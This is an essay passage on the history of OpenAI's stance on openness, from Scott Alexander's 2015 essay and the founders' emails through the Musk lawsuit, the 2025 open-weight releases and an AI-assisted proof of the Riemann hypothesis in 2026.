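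Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, was more sympathetic. She told Vincent that OpenAI had good reasons for withholding details, but that concerns about the centralisation of power were also valid. "It shouldn't be up to individual companies" to decide, she said. She wanted agreed rules, and a larger role for independent bodies in judging a model's risks and whether to release it. Alexander had hoped only that OpenAI's leaders would have some process of their own for deciding what not to share. OpenAI's offer to consult third parties went a little further, but OpenAI would still make the decision, and it had a commercial interest in the outcome.

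None of these critics cited *Should AI Be Open?*, and the articles by Vincent, Kahn and Mollman do not mention it. Several writers compared GPT-4 with OpenAI's 2015 launch announcement, which better supported their argument that OpenAI should share more. Alexander's essay would have helped OpenAI's defenders, but Sutskever did not cite it in the interviews.

### Alexander's retrospective

Alexander had published his own assessment of OpenAI, *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), on his newer blog Astral Codex Ten on 1 March, two weeks before GPT-4. In it, he responds to the same statement by Altman that contains the footnote about openness. He compared Altman's statement to an imagined one from ExxonMobil, a fine statement on climate change in which the company promises to do everything environmentalists ask once climate change becomes a real threat, but neither apologises for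 the past nor plans to stop drilling now.

Alexander complained that OpenAI was "burning timeline", using up the years researchers had left to learn how to control AI. In 2022, forecasts on the site Metaculus put superintelligence around 2043. By the time he wrote, they had moved to 2031, though he thought this was probably an over-reaction. He guessed how OpenAI might justify its speed. A careful laboratory might want to build a lead now and use it to work on safety just before AI becomes dangerous. Fast research now might also use up the easy improvements, so that later progress would depend on buying more computers, which is slow and hard to hide. Or an early scare might prompt governments to act while there was still time.

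Alexander doubted all three arguments. He pointed out that leads did not last, since Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's. The published research he had warned about in 2015 would be an obvious explanation, but he did not offer it. He wrote about speed and did not discuss Altman's admission about openness, although this document was where Altman came closest to conceding Alexander's 2015 argument. The admission was in a footnote, which Alexander may have missed. He also suggested that OpenAI might be "a normal corporation" that did things to make money, which is closer to Sutskever's explanation two weeks later than anything in the 2015 essay.

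Alexander blamed OpenAI's founding for the AI race. He said that people worried about AI in the early 2010s had wanted above all to avoid a race, and planned to let DeepMind, the first big AI company, proceed slowly and carefully. Then Musk founded OpenAI and "murdered that plan". Readers on Astral Codex Ten disputed this. One objected that the chip-maker Nvidia, the big technology companies and academia had certainly not shared this aim. Another doubted that OpenAI had sped anything up by more than twelve months. Alexander's earlier essay gives them some support, since it described a race already under way when OpenAI was six days old.

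## The founders' emails and the return of open models, 2024 to 2026

Seven years before Sutskever said "we were wrong," he had already told OpenAI's other founders in an email that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He was commenting on Alexander's essay, which Alexander had posted sixteen days earlier.

### Less than an hour on 2 January 2016

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote to Musk that morning to congratulate him on landing a Falcon 9 rocket. He then brought up interviews in which Musk, Altman and others had praised open-source AI. He wrote that openness was not "some sort of panacea" for safety and that there were good arguments that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous". He linked to *Should AI Be Open?* for some of the more obvious arguments and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

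Six minutes later Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder. Sutskever replied first, summarizing the argument that if a hard takeoff occurs, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

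Sutskever's summary is better than most later ones because it keeps both of Alexander's premises, whereas the LessWrong user who recalled the essay in 2021 forgot the hard takeoff. But Sutskever changed Alexander's Dr. Amoral from careless to unscrupulous. He also added overwhelming hardware to the scenario, which narrows the source of danger from anybody to a few rich organisations. He did not say how likely he thought a hard takeoff was, and he offered none of the counter-arguments that Hassabis had asked for.

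Sutskever used "the science" to mean published research, which is also what Alexander most wanted OpenAI to hold back. Sutskever instead promised the public a "benefit" from AI, which was vague because people could benefit from an AI without seeing its code or weights, and perhaps without using it.

The founders had reasons to distrust Hassabis. When Altman first proposed the project to Musk in May 2015, he argued that if somebody was going to build AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google, which owned DeepMind, to do it first. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's staff. Openness helped OpenAI recruit, so Hassabis stood to gain if OpenAI gave it up, but he also stood to lose because DeepMind could read whatever OpenAI published.

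### What came out, and when

The public learned of this exchange because Musk sued OpenAI and Altman, accusing them of abandoning the founding mission. OpenAI (2024) replied on 5 March 2024 with a post, *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, signed by Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and two colleagues. They wrote that Musk "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI", and quoted Sutskever's email and Musk's reply, "Yup", as evidence.

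Their quotation stops just before the words about recruitment. OpenAI included those words in the longer text it released with the post, and a GitHub user called sdan (2024) transcribed that text the next day. But OpenAI masked the name of the person who had sent Musk the essay. The name is also blacked out in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a reader's compilation of emails from the lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts. Hassabis's name appears on the version from the 2026 court documents, which the newsletter Internal Tech Emails reprinted that August in *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026).

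OpenAI wanted the exchange to show that Musk could not complain about secrecy he had approved. It does show he accepted that OpenAI would later publish less research. It does not address whether OpenAI could become a business or take money from Microsoft, so OpenAI relied on other emails, mostly from 2017 and 2018, for that part of its defence. The missing words about recruitment would have helped Musk's case more, because they suggest that the founders meant to attract people with a policy they expected to drop, although Musk had replied "Yup" to those words too.

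The case went to a three-week trial in Oakland, California. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, reports that the nine jurors took less than two hours in May 2026 to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers then dismissed the case. Because the verdict concerned only the deadline, it did not settle what the founders had promised about openness or whether OpenAI broke that promise.

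### What the founders already believed

Altman was planning limits on openness before Alexander wrote about OpenAI. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a second batch of emails that OpenAI published in December 2024, includes Altman's plan of 20 November 2015 for the bylaws (OpenAI, 2024). Under the plan, OpenAI would need its board's consent to release any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. Musk objected to other parts of the plan but not to this one. When Alexander ended his essay four weeks later by hoping that OpenAI had a process for deciding what not to share, Altman had already proposed one.

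Set out by date, the founders' statements look like this:

| Date | Who, and to whom | Position on openness |
|---|---|---|
| 24 June 2015 | Altman, to Musk | They would keep discussing which work to open-source and which not |
| 20 November 2015 | Altman, to Musk | The board must approve the release of dangerous technology |
| 11 December 2015 | Altman, to the journalist Steven Levy | Anything OpenAI develops "will be available to everyone" |
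| 2 January 2016 | Sutskever, to the other founders | Share everything for now, and less as AI gets closer |
| 21 March 2016 | Brockman, in a draft answer for *Wired* | Giving research away is best in the short term, perhaps not later |

Altman's remark to Levy differs from the other statements, and it is the one Alexander was answering. He took Altman at his word, as an outsider would. Brockman's draft reply to *Wired*'s fact-checker was more candid. Asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research, he proposed to say that it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology".

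OpenAI's founders knew Alexander's argument within weeks of its publication, and at least one of them could restate it accurately. They accepted part of it but put off acting on it. The picture of Alexander as a prophet whom OpenAI ignored is therefore partly wrong.

The emails are much weaker evidence that the essay caused the later secrecy. Altman's June and November messages came before the essay, so the founders had already considered that some results might be too dangerous to release. Sutskever may also have held his view before he read it. A message from someone at OpenAI bringing up the essay again when the company was deciding how open to be with GPT-2 or GPT-4 would be evidence of influence, but no such message has come to light.

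The emails are also hard to reconcile with what Altman and Sutskever admitted in 2023. Altman wrote then that OpenAI had once thought it should release everything. That matches what he told Levy, but not what he had told Musk. Sutskever said that OpenAI had been flat out wrong because open-sourcing a very powerful AI makes no sense, but he had written something close to this in 2016. Perhaps he meant that the company had shared too much for too long, or that its public position had been wrong whatever its founders thought in private. Either way, he was presenting something he had expected from the start as a change of mind.

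The emails support Alexander's guess that OpenAI was sharing its work to win outside help, since Sutskever gave a similar reason. Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was "to attract top talent". But recruitment was not the only motive. Altman also told Musk that spreading AI among individuals seemed the safest future, and because the email was private, he was not writing to impress recruits.

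### From scarce ideas to scarce hardware

If openness was partly a way to recruit, its value depended on how much OpenAI needed talented people relative to other resources. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that nobody could yet build AI because the key ideas were missing. He wrote that top people produce such ideas and that huge clusters of computers matter less. A laboratory that believes this can reasonably publish its papers freely to attract better researchers.

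By June 2017 his emphasis had changed, and he attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. The next month he wanted to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, and thought laboratories could ultimately build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. Researchers may accept lower pay for the freedom to publish, but investors who put up billions usually want something competitors can't copy. So the reason for sharing had weakened, whether or not anyone had changed their mind about a hard takeoff.

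On 31 January 2018, Musk received an email from someone whose name OpenAI masked when it released the text. The writer argued that rivals can re-implement any published algorithm almost immediately, and that algorithms are "inert" without computing power. The writer warned that if OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google but kept doing research in the open, it might be "making things worse" and helping Google "for free". The writer proposed seeking money, preferably from Tesla, Musk's car company. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman and called it "exactly right".

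Alexander and this writer agree that people can copy published research quickly, but they disagree about who gains from it. Alexander feared that the most careless person in the world would. If the writer is right, that person gets very little, because he can't afford the computers, and the benefit goes to the largest company. That would also undermine OpenAI's original hope of spreading power. The writer's argument is much closer than anything in *Should AI Be Open?* to the competitive reason Sutskever gave for GPT-4's secrecy. OpenAI's Charter, which gave "safety and security concerns" as the reason for its plan to publish less, appeared about ten weeks after Musk forwarded the email. The timing suggests that competition was also on the founders' minds, but doesn't prove that competition shaped the clause.

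### How readers took the emails

The 2024 release delighted hostile readers. On a forum that regularly mocks Alexander and his circle, one user complained that Slate Star Codex posts were steering top-level decisions at OpenAI. The user also thought the founders had admitted to using the image of an open non-profit purely for recruitment, fundraising and marketing. The first charge overstates Alexander's influence, for the reasons above. Sutskever's own words support the second, but "purely" is an exaggeration.

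One reader who shared Alexander's fears could not see why Musk dreaded a victory by Hassabis, whose values seemed decent, or why anyone worried about AGI would want more people to have it. The reader argued that if many people had an AGI, one of them would either lose control of it or use it to do harm. Another reader replied that the founders objected to any single AI in charge of everything, whoever owned it. They were debating the old choice between Dr. Amoral and a monopoly, and neither found a new way to settle it. The first reader did notice that letting anyone query an AI is different from letting anyone modify and redeploy it, a distinction that neither Altman nor Alexander had made in 2015.

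Effective altruists, whose movement funds much of the work on AI risk, debated what to learn from Altman's conduct. One cited old posts as evidence that people in the movement had distrusted OpenAI from early on, including a 2017 post whose author had found nobody willing to defend OpenAI's original plan as their own opinion. Another answered that these early critics had mostly believed OpenAI's promise to be open, but that it had since become closed and more dangerous as a result. An organisation devoted to giving AI away would have struggled to raise the enormous sums that put OpenAI ahead, so by warning about openness the critics had missed the danger of a closed company with a great deal of money.

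That criticism applies to Alexander, who quoted Altman's line about not being a for-profit company without discussing it. But it does not quite refute his argument, because on his premises a closed OpenAI still keeps its methods from careless rivals. The question is whether that benefit outweighs the risk from the faster development that investment pays for. In 2015 he treated secrecy as a way for a careful laboratory to gain time, and did not consider that a laboratory might use secrecy to attract investment and then spend the money on going faster.

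### Open weights again

The first evidence against Sutskever's 2023 forecast that open-sourcing AI would soon look unwise to everyone came from OpenAI's own chief executive. Altman made his remark about being on the wrong side of history in January 2025, and he went further that March in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. OpenAI had told the US government that it was worried about companies building on the "freely available" models of DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory. When the interviewer asked whether the solution was for OpenAI to make its own models freely available, Altman said, "Yeah, I think we should do that."

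His reasons were largely commercial. He expected most models to become commodities, except the most advanced ones, and thought that in five years a site with a billion daily users would be worth more than the best model. A company with that many users loses less by giving a model away. OpenAI now had a competitive reason to release weights, although it had kept GPT-4's details secret because of competition.

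Altman also revised his view of the risk. He called it fair to say that OpenAI had been "too conservative in the past", though he still expected there could be big risks in the future. He said GPT-2 had probably been "totally safe", and he regretted some of the language around its release. He also asked who cares whether OpenAI's model or somebody else's does something bad, since AI was going to spread everywhere. A competitor would naturally think this way, and Alexander's worst case depends on it, because if every developer reasons like this, the least cautious one sets the standard for all of them.

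In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Anyone could download them, alter them and build products on them. OpenAI did not release their training data, and it withheld the weights of GPT-5, which it launched the same week. The company was still less open than Altman had described in 2015.

Sutskever's forecast, as he worded it, was wrong. In late 2026 developers, including Chinese laboratories, were still releasing the weights of strong models, and many people thought they were right to do so. But in 2025 OpenAI gave away lesser models and kept its best one, which is consistent with Sutskever's more careful claim at Stanford, where he condemned open-sourcing only above some level of capability. That claim is hard to test because nobody has agreed on where that level is.

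### The Riemann hypothesis in a month

In Alexander's scenario, a cow-level AI takes only a month to prove the Riemann hypothesis and begin building a ring around the sun. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check every step. The next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked the result, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

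The last stretch was quick. Alpöge's own timeline of the advances covers 41 days, from 6 October to 16 November, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. But AI was already far above the level of a cow on 6 October, when OpenAI announced hundreds of solutions to open problems. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, had at first called this arguably the most earth-shattering event in the history of mathematics. The solutions included a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which human experts had worked through by the time Quanta Magazine published *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Alpöge also guided Claude through months of repeated attempts, according to press reports summarised by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. If GPT-2 is the cow,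 the journey took more than seven years, and the public could use many of the models along the way.

This counts against a jump from cow-level to superhuman intelligence within a month, but it does not show that progress is slow or that people anticipated it. In July, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement they expected one around 2035. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the same methods should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI. A hard takeoff from the present level therefore remains possible.

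Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agrees that very capable AI is close but considers it lucky for safety that AI became superhuman at research before it could act with broad autonomy in the real world. Alexander's single scale of intelligence does not allow for that order. He put the proof and the ring around the sun in the same month because he imagined one general intelligence that rises all at once, but only the proof arrived in 2026.

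The version of the essay that its first readers saw in December 2015 used a different test, in which the AI solves P = NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. That question is still open. In the week after Alpöge's announcement, bettors raised the chance that someone will settle it before 2028 from about 5% to more than 50%, which Mowshowitz considers an overreaction.
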